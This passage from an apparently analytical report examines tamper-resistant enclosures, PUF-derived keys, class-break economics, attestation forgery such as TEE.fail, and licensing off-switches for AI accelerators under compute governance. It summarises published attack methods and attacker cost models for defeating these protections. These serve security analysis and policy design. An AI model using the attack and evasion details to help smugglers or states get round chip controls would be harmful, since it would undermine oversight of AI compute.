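*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues) describes a PUF built into the covers of a whole circuit board instead of into a chip. One cover sits above the board and one below, with further barriers inside the board's edges. The researchers tested 115 of the upper covers.

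Each is a flexible circuit board 140 mm across and 0.24 mm thick. One layer has 16 electrodes that transmit a signal and another has 16 that receive it, with grounded copper shields on both sides. The electrodes are folded tracks 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart, so any hole 0.3 mm across cuts at least one electrode in each layer. The researchers chose this size because payment-industry test rules imply it and because they knew of no finer commercial mesh.

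The 16 transmitting and 16 receiving electrodes form 256 pairs, each with a capacitance of about 50 picofarads. Manufacturing variations make neighbouring capacitances differ by about 30 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of the total. To measure such a small difference, the circuit sends opposite signals through two neighbouring transmitting electrodes. If their capacitances to a receiving electrode are C + v₁ and C + v₂, the received current is proportional to

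(C + v₁) − (C + v₂) = v₁ − v₂

and the large common part cancels out. The 256 capacitances yield 128 such differences.

The circuit rounds each difference to one of 40 values. Values near the middle are more common than extreme ones, which brings the min-entropy down to 3.46 bits per difference, or about 443 bits for the cover. Error correction, which Immler and colleagues left for later work, will reduce this further. Neighbouring differences are also slightly related, so an attacker who knew some of them could guess the rest a little more easily.

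At room temperature, at most 0.1% of the differences were wrong, so up to one in eight readings of 128 differences would contain an error. Between −20 and +60 °C, typically fewer than three to five of the 128 were wrong, although the researchers tested only three covers over that range.

### What a hole does to the key

A cut transmitting electrode upsets all 16 differences that depend on it, and a cut receiving electrode upsets eight. One difference belongs to both groups, so a single hole changes at least

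16 + 8 − 1 = 23

of the 128. In the experiments, the damage was often greater. One 0.3 mm hole changed 47 differences, and another, close to where the signal enters the cover, changed all but one.

The researchers also drilled holes and then reconnected the cut electrodes. In the last column below, the assumed attacker knows all the undamaged differences and has 10,000 accelerators that each test ten billion keys a second, as in earlier examples.

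| Damage | Differences changed | Min-entropy lost | Time to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | 80 bits | About 380 years |
| 5 mm hole, electrodes reconnected | 18 | 62 bits | About 13 hours |
| 0.3 mm hole, electrodes reconnected | 8 | 28 bits | Less than a second |

A skilled repair can therefore preserve enough of the PUF for a computer to find the rest. Immler and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest materials that are harder to repair. They also made the larger repair easier than it would be in practice by removing the chip's package beforehand and reconnecting the inner electrodes before mounting the cover.

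Finding the undamaged differences would also be difficult. X-ray images showed the tracks clearly but gave no useful information about the capacitances. A fine probe adds more than 20 femtofarads of capacitance, nearly as much as the variation it would have to measure. The attacker would probably have to measure the capacitances from the chip inside the enclosure, and the researchers did not know how anyone could do that through a single 0.3 mm hole.

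A separate check detected all of these attacks, including the repaired ones. It measures each capacitance directly, without subtracting its neighbour's, and raises an alarm if one differs from the average by more than 15%. But this is weaker protection than destroying the key, because the check fails if an attacker disables it, while no change to the circuit can recover information that the hole destroyed.

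Some attacks remain untested. For example, the researchers lacked the tools to patch a hole with a piece cut from another cover. They did not claim complete protection, and aimed for roughly level 3 of the older FIPS standard, which is well below the protection needed against an attack by a state.

### Slow measurement at start-up, fast alarms afterwards

While the module is off, a hole in the cover destroys the key without any circuit having to react. Once the module starts, the rebuilt key is in memory and a hole no longer erases it, so the same electrodes must act as an alarm for as long as the module runs.

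The two jobs need different measurements. At start-up, the circuit has to detect any tampering that happened while the power was off, so precision matters more than speed. It averages ten readings of each difference, which cuts the noise by about 70% and takes roughly 0.4 seconds. Averaging 20 readings would take almost 0.8 seconds and reduce the noise only a little further.

During operation, the circuit can measure the whole mesh in about 38 milliseconds by taking one reading of each difference. A drill moving at 1 mm a second needs 0.24 seconds to pass through the cover. The single-reading measurement would check the mesh six times in that period, while the slow measurement would not finish once. A faster check for cut or shorted electrodes runs between these measurements. Immler and colleagues estimate that a circuit with more parallel parts could measure every difference in under 5 milliseconds.

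If γ(t) is one of the differences at time t, the module erases its keys when

|γ(t) − γ(0)| ≥ p  or  |γ(t) − γ(t − 1)| ≥ q

where γ(0) is the start-up value, γ(t − 1) is the previous reading, and p and q are limits that the designer sets. The limit p catches slow damage that builds up over many readings, and q catches sudden damage. To guard against someone who breaks in quickly and destroys the measuring circuit, that circuit continuously sends two signals to the rest of the module. The module erases its keys if the signals report tampering or stop.

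This combination removes the need for a battery that lasts for years, because the module has no key to erase and no sensors to power when it is off. When it is on, the sensors run from the module's main supply. The module still needs enough stored energy to finish an erasure if an attacker cuts the power, but erasure takes a fraction of a second, so a capacitor might be enough.

A cover without a battery is also simpler to ship and can be stored indefinitely. Immler and colleagues say that battery-backed modules typically travel by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs, and that one HP module relied on ten batteries. If a battery-free module gets too cold in transit, no alarm goes off, and the module can rebuild its key once it has warmed up.

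False alarms also do less harm. An alarm during operation erases only the working copy of the key, and an intact cover supplies the key again at the next start. The 100 false alarms a year in the earlier fleet of 100,000 accelerators would cause 100 restarts instead of 100 lost identities. However, an attacker can try again after any attack that leaves the cover intact. Immler and colleagues suggest blowing fuses when the module detects an attack, which would prevent further attempts but make the effects of false alarms permanent again.

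An attack through the power cable leaves the cover intact. If an attacker could freeze the module with a sudden voltage drop, as in the Chypnosis experiments, the sensors would stop while the key stayed in its register, and the attacker could then drill through the cover undetected. Voltage regulators and capacitors inside the cover would make such a drop much harder to produce, but the module would still need registers that clear without a clock. Immler and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

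Their implementation uses the DICE scheme to combine the cover's key with a secret inside the chip, so an attacker who extracts the chip's secret still needs the cover's key. An accelerator designer could store the chip's secret in fuses or derive it from an SRAM PUF.

### Fitting a cover around a liquid-cooled accelerator

O'Gara and colleagues, who include Immler, still list tamper protection against well-resourced attackers as an open problem for AI chips. Heat is the most obvious obstacle. Immler's design puts a heatsink inside the closed cover, which suits a small cryptographic module but not a chip that produces 1,200 watts. The cover also cannot go between the chip and its cooler, because its roughly 0.13 mm of insulation would make the chip nearly 500 °C hotter, by the earlier calculation for a plastic film.

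The cover would therefore have to enclose the cold plate, the metal block through which the coolant flows, and let the pipes pass through its wall. A pipe 10 mm wide needs an opening more than 30 times as wide as the holes the mesh can detect. The designer would have to protect that opening with bends or barriers that also contribute to the key. Otherwise, an attacker could drain the coolant while the power is off and enter through the pipe without changing the PUF.

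Alternatively, the cold plate could form part of the wall, with a thin coating PUF between it and the chip. The Philips coating was 6 micrometres thick. Even if it conducted heat as poorly as plastic, it would make the chip only about 22 °C hotter, and a mineral coating should add less. But the sensors for the coating sit in the chip's metal layers, and today's accelerators have no metal layers on the back. Backside power delivery would put metal there, but it is unclear whether it would leave room for sensors.

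Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip-level enclosure might improve security by reducing the area that attackers can target, but that a larger enclosure may still be needed to keep tools away from the chip's surface. A coated chip inside a measured cover would provide both, but two sets of measurements would then have to work every time.

Changes in temperature would make the key harder to rebuild. To tolerate them, the designer has to round the differences more coarsely. Immler and colleagues set the width of each rounding step to

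w = 2 · 3.29 · σ + 2d

where σ is the noise and d is the largest drift that remains after correction for temperature. In their tests, σ was about 0.5 femtofarads and d about 1.7, which gives a step of 6.8 femtofarads. If conditions around an accelerator tripled the drift, the step would roughly double. The cover would still provide more than three bits on average from each difference, but damage would have to shift a difference about twice as far to change the key reliably. That would help most with small, well-repaired holes, which are already the hardest to detect.

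Electrical noise may be an even bigger problem. The circuit measures currents of less than a few nanoamperes, while an accelerator draws more than 1,000 amperes through regulators that switch rapidly. The test module had space for an FPGA, but the researchers had not installed one, so they measured their covers without a large processor running inside. Power could enter the enclosure at 48 volts, which would reduce the current through the wall to about 25 amperes, but the regulators would then sit inside and add heat and interference. The network cables also need protected openings.

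Measuring a whole computer with radio waves avoids the need for a close-fitting cover. *Enclosure-PUF*, by Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte, presents a way to protect secrets in ordinary computers without a circuit that detects attacks or deletes data, and describes it as easy to retrofit. Deriving a key from radio measurements is harder than using them as an alarm, because an alarm only needs to recognise a large change, while a key must be exactly the same each time after error correction. Even the radio alarms described earlier had trouble with a running fan.

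Any cover that supplies a key also complicates repairs. Even the legitimate owner of Immler's module cannot service the parts inside, because opening it destroys the key. An accelerator in such a cover would have to go back to a trusted workshop for repairs, and the workshop would fit a new cover, enrol it and certify a new identity. By the earlier failure estimates, a single accelerator would need this less than once on average in its service life, but a tray of four would need it about twice. An enclosure PUF therefore suits a single accelerator much better than a tray or a rack.

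## Whether breaking one chip breaks the rest

A class break is an attack that, once developed on one device, works cheaply on every device of its kind. *Tamper Resistance* mentions the Mifare contactless card, whose reverse engineering compromised many building locks and transport ticketing systems. Most of the attacks described so far would be expensive the first time anyone tried them on an AI accelerator, but the threat to a rule that covers a whole fleet depends more on the cost of repeating them on thousands of chips.

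### What each extra chip costs the attacker

Suppose that an attacker spends F on research and then breaks n chips. Each attempt costs c in labour and equipment and succeeds with probability s, and each failure destroys a chip worth V. A success takes 1/s attempts on average, of which (1 − s)/s fail, so the average cost per broken chip is

F/n + (c + (1 − s)V) / s

The table leaves out research and uses illustrative values of $5,000 for c and $30,000 for V.

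| Success rate per attempt | Cost if a failure leaves the chip usable | Cost if a failure destroys the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5,600 | $8,900 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $320,000 |

Zeroization adds the difference between the two cost columns. That is only about $3,300 per key against an attacker who succeeds nine times in ten, but $30,000 against one who succeeds half the time. In the earlier glitching example, where an attacker used up about 900 chips for each key, the destroyed chips alone would cost $27 million.

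These figures apply only if a failed attempt makes the chip worthless. If the alarm erases only the identity key, the chip can still compute, so V may be far below the purchase price. The success rate will also rise as the attacker gains practice.

Research costs matter most to an attacker who needs few chips. If F is $10 million, the first key costs more than $10 million, but spread over 10,000 chips, the research adds only $1,000 per chip. At a 50% success rate, breaking 10,000 chips would cost $410 million. The clandestine project in Petrie's threat model has a budget of $1 billion, so it could afford that. The total would exceed $1 billion only if the defences held the success rate below about 27%.

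In a class break, c is close to zero and s is close to one, so the cost per chip is close to F/n. The same $10 million of research would then come to $1,000 per chip across 10,000 chips and $100 per chip across 100,000.

### The argument for a different key in every chip

Rohlf argued in 2024 that defeating a governance mechanism should be very expensive, with the attack "at best scaling linearly" with the number of chips. He said that if every chip had the same memory flaw that let attackers run their own code, a single attack would work on all of them and cost very little. The cost could be much higher, he argued, if attackers had to reverse-engineer a PUF with custom hardware to get each chip's unique key.

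The second case doesn't strictly need a PUF, since a random key stored in fuses would also be unique to each chip. A PUF may raise c, but the linear growth comes from giving each chip its own key.

Individual keys make the total cost grow with the number of chips only if four other things are true:

- No secret that the chips share protects the individual keys or depends on them.
- Extraction remains skilled work on every chip.
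- The attacker needs many keys.
- No common flaw or leaked signing key lets the attacker avoid extraction altogether.

### Shared secrets behind individual keys

In the 1990s, pay-TV subscriber cards often contained the same secret key, so one compromised card allowed pirates to make any number of counterfeits. By contrast, a thief who breaks a bank card can steal only from that account. The pay-TV industry responded by putting several keys or algorithms in each card and keeping some in reserve. When pirate cards appeared, the broadcaster sent a command that made the genuine cards switch to a reserve key or algorithm, and the pirates' customers lost their channels until someone repeated the attack. According to Anderson, this worked until attackers found a way to read out a card's whole memory.

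*Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* explains that Intel gives each processor unique root secrets but encrypts them with a key shared by every chip of the same generation. Intel encrypts the secrets before writing them to the fuses, so a laboratory that images the fuses sees only encrypted values. Positive Technologies, the security company that published the paper, extracted the shared key from two generations of low-power processors, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. The flaw is in the hardware, so Intel cannot remove it from existing chips with a firmware update.

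This removed the protection that encryption gave the fuse values across a whole generation of chips. It was not a complete class break, because an attacker still has to obtain the encrypted values from each target chip. The loss is permanent. Intel's firmware normally recovers from a leak by computing new keys from the root secret and a higher version number, but an attacker who has the root secret can compute them too.

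Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) hides a program's data from the rest of the computer. In August 2024, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted an SGX root key. Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted, and that even a decrypted key would apply only to the system under attack. In March 2026, the researcher announced that he had also extracted the "Global Wrapping Key", which decrypts those device-specific keys. Intel (2026) said that the issue affects only the Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh platforms, and that the tested machines lacked recent updates and a recommended setting. The encryption Intel cited in 2024 no longer protects those platforms, but an attacker still has to extract each chip's key separately.

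An accelerator designer can avoid this weakness by wrapping each chip's fused secret under a key from the chip's own PUF. The wrapping keys, like the secrets they protect, would then differ from chip to chip.

Shared secrets can also lie outside the chip. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes an attack on software that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs and relies on SGX to hide the disc keys. The researchers took attestation keys from one outdated machine and used them to obtain disc keys that let anyone play the films. Although every attestation key was unique, any of them gave access to the same disc keys. An AI company that sent its model's decryption key to any accelerator with a valid attestation would run the same risk, since one stolen attestation key could expose the model.

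### When extraction becomes a product

A skilled attacker can sometimes package an attack for people who have no skill. After the Nintendo Switch games console launched in March 2017, a group called Team Xecuter developed a kit that defeated its security and let owners install the group's own firmware. The group earned tens of millions of dollars, according to IPR Center (2022), a summary from a US government office for intellectual-property crime. US prosecutors put the losses to games companies at over $65 million, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Gary Bowser sentenced to over three years in prison over Switch hacks*. Gary Bowser, the group's main salesperson, received a 40-month prison sentence.

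Team Xecuter paid for the research once, so each customer had to pay only for a kit. The glitching attachment that Bittner and colleagues described for Nvidia's Tegra X2 would be a similar kit. Accelerators have far fewer owners than games consoles, but one smuggling network could own thousands of them and commission a kit for its own use. Prosecution also deters a commercial seller more than it would deter a state.

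Automation changes the result of the cost model considerably. If practice and special-purpose equipment cut the work per chip to $200 and raised the success rate to 99%, the cost would be

(200 + 0.01 × 30,000) / 0.99 ≈ $505

per chip, even with zeroization. Ten thousand chips would cost about $5 million plus the research. The chips could all have different keys and the attack would still be cheap.

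Other products have resisted automation for longer. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Microsoft engineer Chen (2019) said that people had modified every earlier games console to enable piracy, but that the Xbox One had lasted almost six years. In 2026, Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated what TechSpot (2026) calls the first public, reproducible break of its hardware defences. The attack glitches the console's permanent start-up code, so Microsoft cannot patch it. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes the attack as limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use, though useful for studying the firmware.

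Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* says the attack took between about 100,000 and several million restarts. That was possible because a failed attempt only meant restarting the console, so the V term in the model was zero. If the console had detected 1% of the glitches and erased its keys each time, 100,000 attempts would have ruined about 1,000 consoles.

Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be secure against non-invasive attacks, which an attacker can repeat on many devices, but only resistant to invasive attacks, which are harder to scale. This is sensible as long as opening an enclosure remains slow work for a specialist. A state that planned to unlock 100,000 accelerators would have reason to automate that work, and nobody has published an estimate of what automating it would cost.

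### How many keys the attacker needs

The number of breaks depends on the attacker's purpose. The table assumes that no shared flaw offers a way around the work.

| What the attacker wants to do | Keys or chips to break | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Run 10,000 chips without licences | 10,000 | The cost of each break |
| Answer location checks for 10,000 chips moved abroad | 10,000 | The cost of each break, and revocation |
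| Pass off unprotected computers as genuine chips | One | Revocation, if anyone notices |
| Read data that every chip decrypts with the same key | One | Nothing, once the data is out |

Rohlf's argument is strongest for licences, because each chip enforces its own licence. It also holds for location checks if the regulator has a list of chips and expects an answer from each. Someone who steals one key can then answer for only one missing chip.

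Individual keys barely help when a verifier accepts an attestation from any genuine chip, because the attacker needs only one key. Security then depends on how difficult and expensive it is to extract that key, and research can quickly make extraction easier once someone publishes the method.

### TEE.fail and Nvidia's attestation

The clearest example is an attack, disclosed in October 2025, on trusted execution environments, the protected parts of a server processor that keep data hidden from whoever operates the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tapped the connection between an Intel server processor and its memory and extracted a key that certifies the machine's attestations. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless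 TEEs* reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

The machine had Intel's highest trust status, so a verifier would have seen no warning about old firmware or a known fault. The researchers could use the machine's key on any computer to sign any attestation report, including reports for TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines.

The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, without requiring a key from an Nvidia GPU. A customer who rents a protected GPU normally checks two attestations, one from the GPU and one from the processor that controls it. The researchers forged the processor's attestation and presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications accepted both attestations even though their work ran without protection. The GPU's signature was valid, but the only evidence that the GPU belonged to that machine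 came from a processor whose key the researchers had stolen.

Nvidia's white paper covers taps on the GPU's connections, but this tap was on another company's processor. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for its own affected processors because it also considers these attacks out of scope. Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

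A better PUF in the GPU would not have prevented any of this. The designer of an attestation scheme has to protect every key a verifier relies on, and the easiest one to steal may belong to a different chip. Running the checks inside the accelerator, or binding the GPU to its processor in a way the processor cannot forge, would remove the dependence on the other chip's key.

### Revoking a stolen identity

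Once the manufacturer knows that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate. The TEE.fail researchers released a bot that produced false attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel added the key to its revocation lists and told verifiers to download lists issued after 9 November 2025. A verifier with an older copy would still accept the forgeries, and the sample checking tool that came with the bot used an older copy.

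Intel learned of that key because the researchers publicised the bot. A smuggler or a spy would use a stolen key quietly, so verifiers need their own ways to detect its use. If each false attestation has a 1% chance of exposing the key, an attacker can make 100 on average before the key is revoked. If the key cost $1,000, each false attestation would cost $10. Raising the chance of exposure to 10% would reduce the average to 10 false attestations, at $100 each.

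Verifiers can look for an identity that is used in two distant places at almost the same time, appears with different firmware for different customers, or is credited with more computation in a day than one chip can perform. But they can detect these conflicts only by comparing their records, which would also reveal who rents which chips. A cloud company might refuse to share that information with competitors or a foreign regulator.

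Duplicate detection also works much better against thieves than against owners. If someone steals a key from a chip that its owner still uses honestly, the chip and the copy will eventually produce conflicting records. But an owner who extracts the key can stop the original from responding. The decoy computer in the earlier smuggling example would then be the only device using that identity, and the records would look normal.

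*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that after TEE.fail and a related attack on older memory, every network relying on attestation that published a response either already had admission controls beyond the attestation or added them. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing individual processors known to be in physically secure places. An attacker with a key from any other processor could then no longer join.

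Intel has also designed a way for a data centre operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity and invalidates old endorsements, which would help with recovery after a leak. The signed statement is useful to a cloud customer who trusts the data centre but wants to exclude machines kept elsewhere. An export rule couldn't rely on it, because the operator may be the one evading the rule. An inspector could sign instead, but would have to visit each site.

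### Common flaws and leaked signing keys

A chip's individual key is irrelevant if an attacker can make the chip ignore it or use it on command. The memory flaw in Rohlf's example would allow this, and so would a flaw in permanent start-up code. Rohlf also warned that these mechanisms would be harder to update than ordinary software because an adversary would have them. A licensing scheme could refuse licences to chips with outdated firmware, but an attacker who had already used the flaw to disable the licence check would not need a licence.

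Stealing the manufacturer's signing keys would be worse still. An attacker with the private key that signs firmware could write a version that skips every check, and secure boot would accept it on every chip that trusts that key. The key that signs identity certificates would let them issue valid certificates for chips that don't exist.

The factory may also have copies of the chips' secrets. Positive Technologies describes a secure Intel facility that generates each processor's fuse secrets and sends them to the production line. Anyone who copied all of these secrets at that stage would not need to open any chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain root keys and that a government could force them to hand these over, though it presents this as speculation.

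PUFs and on-chip key generation help more with this problem than they did in Rohlf's original comparison. In the prototype by Sisinni and colleagues, the chip generates its own secret, so the manufacturer has no list of secrets that could leak.

Diagnostic tools can also expose secrets on many chips. Positive Technologies reports that Intel's start-up code leaves the fuse secrets accessible to a special debugging module, which Intel does not include in the firmware it distributes. Positive Technologies has never seen the module, but argues that it could give Intel's engineers access to the secrets of any platform. If accelerators accepted a similar module, anyone who obtained the signing key could sign one that reads their secrets.

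### Switches with no secret on the chip

A designer can also avoid putting secrets on the chip. The blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* check licences with a public key, so an attacker who reads everything on the die finds nothing to copy. Each block works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authorising body, probably through the chip's owner.
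3. The authorising body signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops the piece of logic that it controls.

That logic might add numbers or route data. If an attacker removes a block without replacing its function, the chip gives wrong results. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old licence or an old attestation.

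In most security problems, a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that thousands of blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to defeat nearly all of them without damaging the chip. Suppose that unlocking one chip takes 1,000 separate circuit edits, each of which takes an hour on a $100-an-hour instrument and succeeds 99.9% of the time. The chance that all of them succeed is

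0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

With c at $100,000 and V at $30,000, the cost model gives about $320,000 per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $3.2 billion and require about 3,100 instruments running for a year. At 10,000 edits per chip, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive.

This calculation assumes that the attacker must make the edits one at a time. That assumption could fail if the blocks share a weakness, such as a random number generator that repeats its output when someone disturbs the power supply, or if the chip has a useful data path that no block controls. Petrie recommends checking the layout for such paths and mixing several block designs, so that one flaw does not open them all. The paper analyses a design without testing a chip, so the success rate and the time per edit are guesses.

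One of the alternative designs uses no cryptography. The block and the authorising body share 10,000 secret bits, which could come from fuses or a PUF, and each licence reveals the 50 that the block asks for. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the rest of a licence would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or a year at one attempt per second. But an attacker who could get a new request after every wrong guess would sometimes be asked mostly for known bits. Each attempt would then have a (3/4)⁵⁰ chance of success, so the attacker would need about 1.8 million attempts on average. Even with a one-second delay for the request and another for the check, that would take about six weeks.

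In the main design, a class break would come from stealing the authorising body's private key rather than from breaking one chip. The thief could issue unlimited licences for every chip that accepts its signatures. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. Both would reduce the risk, but the public key is part of the circuit, so the authorising body cannot replace it in chips already sold. After a theft, those chips would accept forged licences for as long as they worked, whereas a stolen identity key can be revoked.

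An authorising body cannot tell which chip sent a random number. A company with 1,000 approved chips could switch them off and forward requests from 1,000 smuggled ones. Limiting the number of licences would cap how many chips the company could run at once but would not reveal where they were. To check their location, the designer would have to put a secret identity key back on each chip.

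## What the protections add to the cost of a chip

A regulator who wants these protections has to weigh the attacker's costs against what chipmakers and their customers would pay. No manufacturer has published the cost of adding a PUF or a tamper-responsive enclosure to an AI accelerator, so any estimate must combine a few published figures with assumptions. Even by a rough estimate, an SRAM PUF and a sensing enclosure would cost very different amounts.

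### Costs per design, per chip and per year

If a company spends D on designing a protection, builds it into N chips, spends u on each chip in the factory and y on each chip per year of use, the cost per chip over T years is

D/N + u + yT

| Cost | When someone pays it | SRAM PUF | Sensing enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | Once per design | Error correction, key derivation, start-up code | Cover, sensors, alarm circuits, new cooling |
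| Masks and process steps | Masks once per design, steps on every chip | None beyond the standard process | A separate assembly step |
| Die area | Every chip | Very little | Little or none |
| Enrolment and testing | Every chip | Several readings of the cells | A check of every cover |
| Lost yield | Every chip | Chips with cells that are too noisy | Faulty covers and assembly damage |
| Enclosure and battery | Every enclosure, plus replacement batteries | None | Cover, measuring circuit, stored energy |
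| Cooling | At purchase and throughout use | None | Heat has to cross the boundary |
| Repairs and false alarms | Throughout use | Occasional failed starts | Reopened enclosures, replaced keys or chips |

An SRAM PUF uses ordinary memory cells, so it needs no extra masks (the patterned plates used to print each layer of a chip) if the designers include it from the start. If they find a mistake in the PUF after manufacture, they may have to buy new masks. A coating PUF like the one Philips built adds a manufacturing step for every chip.

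### An SRAM PUF for about $85

Take an accelerator that sells for $30,000, as in the attacker's cost model, with a die of 800 mm² that costs $400 to make. A PUF block of 0.1 mm² would occupy

0.1 / 800 = 0.0125%

of the die, or 5 cents' worth of silicon. The memory cells would be a tiny part of that. On TSMC's 5-nanometre process, the 5,400 cells in the earlier repetition-code example would take up about 0.0001 mm², a thousandth of the block. The rest is room for error correction, hashing and control circuits.

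Some chips need no new circuits for a PUF. wolfSSL, a security software company, offers an SRAM PUF as a software option that uses memory the chip already has. The company says a separate security chip adds cost, takes up board space and brings in another supplier. An accelerator's designer would still have to reserve the memory cells that the PUF uses.

Design costs far more than silicon. A $50 million effort spread over one million chips adds

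$50,000,000 / 1,000,000 = $50

to each. That budget is probably generous for one block. Serge Leef, in slides for a 2022 workshop on hardware security, put the cost of a complete but simple system chip at $30 million or more, with a design cycle of nine to twelve months. Chips on the newest processes cost much more. According to NIST, over half the cost of a new chip design goes to functional verification, which means checking that the circuit does what its designers intended. Attacking finished samples with lasers and voltage glitches would be an additional expense.

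The remaining costs depend on the factory. The example assumes that enrolment takes ten seconds on a tester that costs $360 an hour, and that one finished chip in 1,000 has a PUF too noisy to use.

| Item | How the example values it | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 0.0125% of the selling price, as if the block displaced computing circuits | $4 |
| Design and verification | $50 million over one million chips | $50 |
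| Enrolment | Ten seconds of tester time | $1 |
| Lost yield | One $30,000 chip in 1,000 | $30 |
| Total | | $85 |

The total is about 0.3% of the selling price. Testing earlier could reduce it, because a factory that rejects a bare die before attaching memory loses a $400 die instead of a finished accelerator. The lost yield would then cost 40 cents per chip.

Production volume affects the cost per chip more than the size of the PUF does. With 100,000 chips instead of a million, the design cost rises to $500 per chip and the total to $535, or 1.8% of the price. A small company would therefore pay proportionally more than Nvidia, unless it could use a shared design such as Caliptra.

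Delay could cost more than any of these items. A manufacturer that sells a million of these chips in a year takes in $2.5 billion a month, so launching one month late would postpone sales worth 50 times the design budget. The manufacturer would probably recover most of those sales later, but it still has reason to resist a late design change, however little the change adds to the cost of each chip.

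### Why an enclosure would cost more

Most of an enclosure's cost comes from its parts and from years of use, so making more enclosures does less to lower the cost of each one. The next example assumes one accelerator in its own enclosure for three years. The amounts are illustrative because nobody has published a price for an enclosure that can hold a 1,200-watt chip.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per chip |
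|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | $50 million over one million chips | $50 |
| Cover, sensors and stored energy | $300 in parts and assembly | $300 |
| Repairs | Half of the hardware failures require opening the cover, at an extra $1,000 each time | $260 |
| False alarms | One in 1,000 years, each destroying a $30,000 chip | $90 |
| Cooling | The chip runs 1% slower | $300 |
| Total | | $1,000 |

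The repair figure uses the earlier estimate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which gives about 0.53 failures per accelerator in three years. The extra $1,000 would pay for transport to a trusted workshop, a new cover and a new certificate. It does not include the computing time lost while the accelerator is away.

A less reliable sensor would quickly become the largest expense. At one false alarm per 100 years, the cost would rise from $90 to $900 per chip. An enclosure PUF would avoid most of this expense because a false alarm would require only a restart. It would also save money on batteries and special shipping.

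Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would accept an extra cost for flexHEG of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% if there is high-level support. For a $30,000 chip, that is $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000. The SRAM PUF in the example fits easily within the lowest range. Developers would accept the enclosure, which adds 3.3%, only if a regulation required it or senior decision-makers wanted it.

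Applying the percentages to the chip alone is a strict test, since Petrie and Aarne are concerned with the total cost of a data centre. But the enclosure example leaves out the guarantee processor that flexHEG also needs. The percentages are judgements about what buyers would tolerate, and Petrie and Aarne cite no survey of buyers to support them.

A cheaper enclosure may be enough for some purposes. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) argues that an enclosure can be a strong deterrent without being tamper-proof, provided that tampering is expensive enough or risks destroying the chip. In the attacker's cost model, destroying the chip after each failed attempt added $30,000 to the cost of each key for an attacker who succeeded half the time. That increase would justify a $1,000 enclosure against smugglers, but it would hardly matter to a government that needed only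 one key.

### What large FPGAs show

Some FPGAs already include both kinds of protection on the die. Microchip's PolarFire SoC has an SRAM PUF and a module that can erase the chip when it detects tampering. AMD's Versal and Intel's Stratix 10 families, which include much larger chips made on 7- and 14-nanometre processes, also offer PUF-protected keys and tamper responses. Manufacturers can therefore put these circuits on large, complex dies, enrol them in volume and sell the chips.

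FPGA prices don't show what the protection costs, because manufacturers don't publish separate prices for the same FPGA with and without it. The customers also differ. A company that buys an FPGA often wants the protection to keep competitors from copying the design it loads onto the chip, while an accelerator's owner would be paying for protection against its own tampering.

FPGAs also do not help to estimate the price of an enclosure, because their sensors are on the die and they produce much less heat than a 1,200-watt accelerator. The Chypnosis attack on the PolarFire SoC showed that a product on sale is not necessarily secure enough. An accelerator's designers would have to pay to verify the countermeasure and test it against attacks.

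### Does security take space from computing?

Rohlf objected that security circuits on a GPU take up die area that could hold more cores. He also expected a pure hardware mechanism to cost more per chip than firmware and to be less flexible, though harder to defeat.

The objection is right in principle, but the areas involved are small. Even the off-switches in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which spread thousands of security blocks across the die, would use little of it. Ansari gives a limit of 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks on Nvidia's H100 would need at most

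10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of its transistors. Ansari puts the share of die area at under 1%. If the blocks displaced the same proportion of computing, they would cost $150 per chip at the selling price, and an operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose the equivalent of 500.

Adding a PUF might not reduce a chip's computing power. The full H100 die has 144 clusters of cores, but Nvidia sells it with at most 132 switched on so that it can use dies with a few faulty clusters. A 0.1 mm² PUF is much smaller than one cluster, so it would probably not change the number of working clusters Nvidia can sell on each chip.

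Rohlf's argument is stronger when applied to performance. If the protected boundary is the die, everything that leaves it needs encryption, including traffic to the memory beside it. Petrie and Aarne estimated the work this would take on an H100, assuming 75 operations per byte and a chip that performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. For the 900 gigabytes a second that can travel between GPUs, the share is

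900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%
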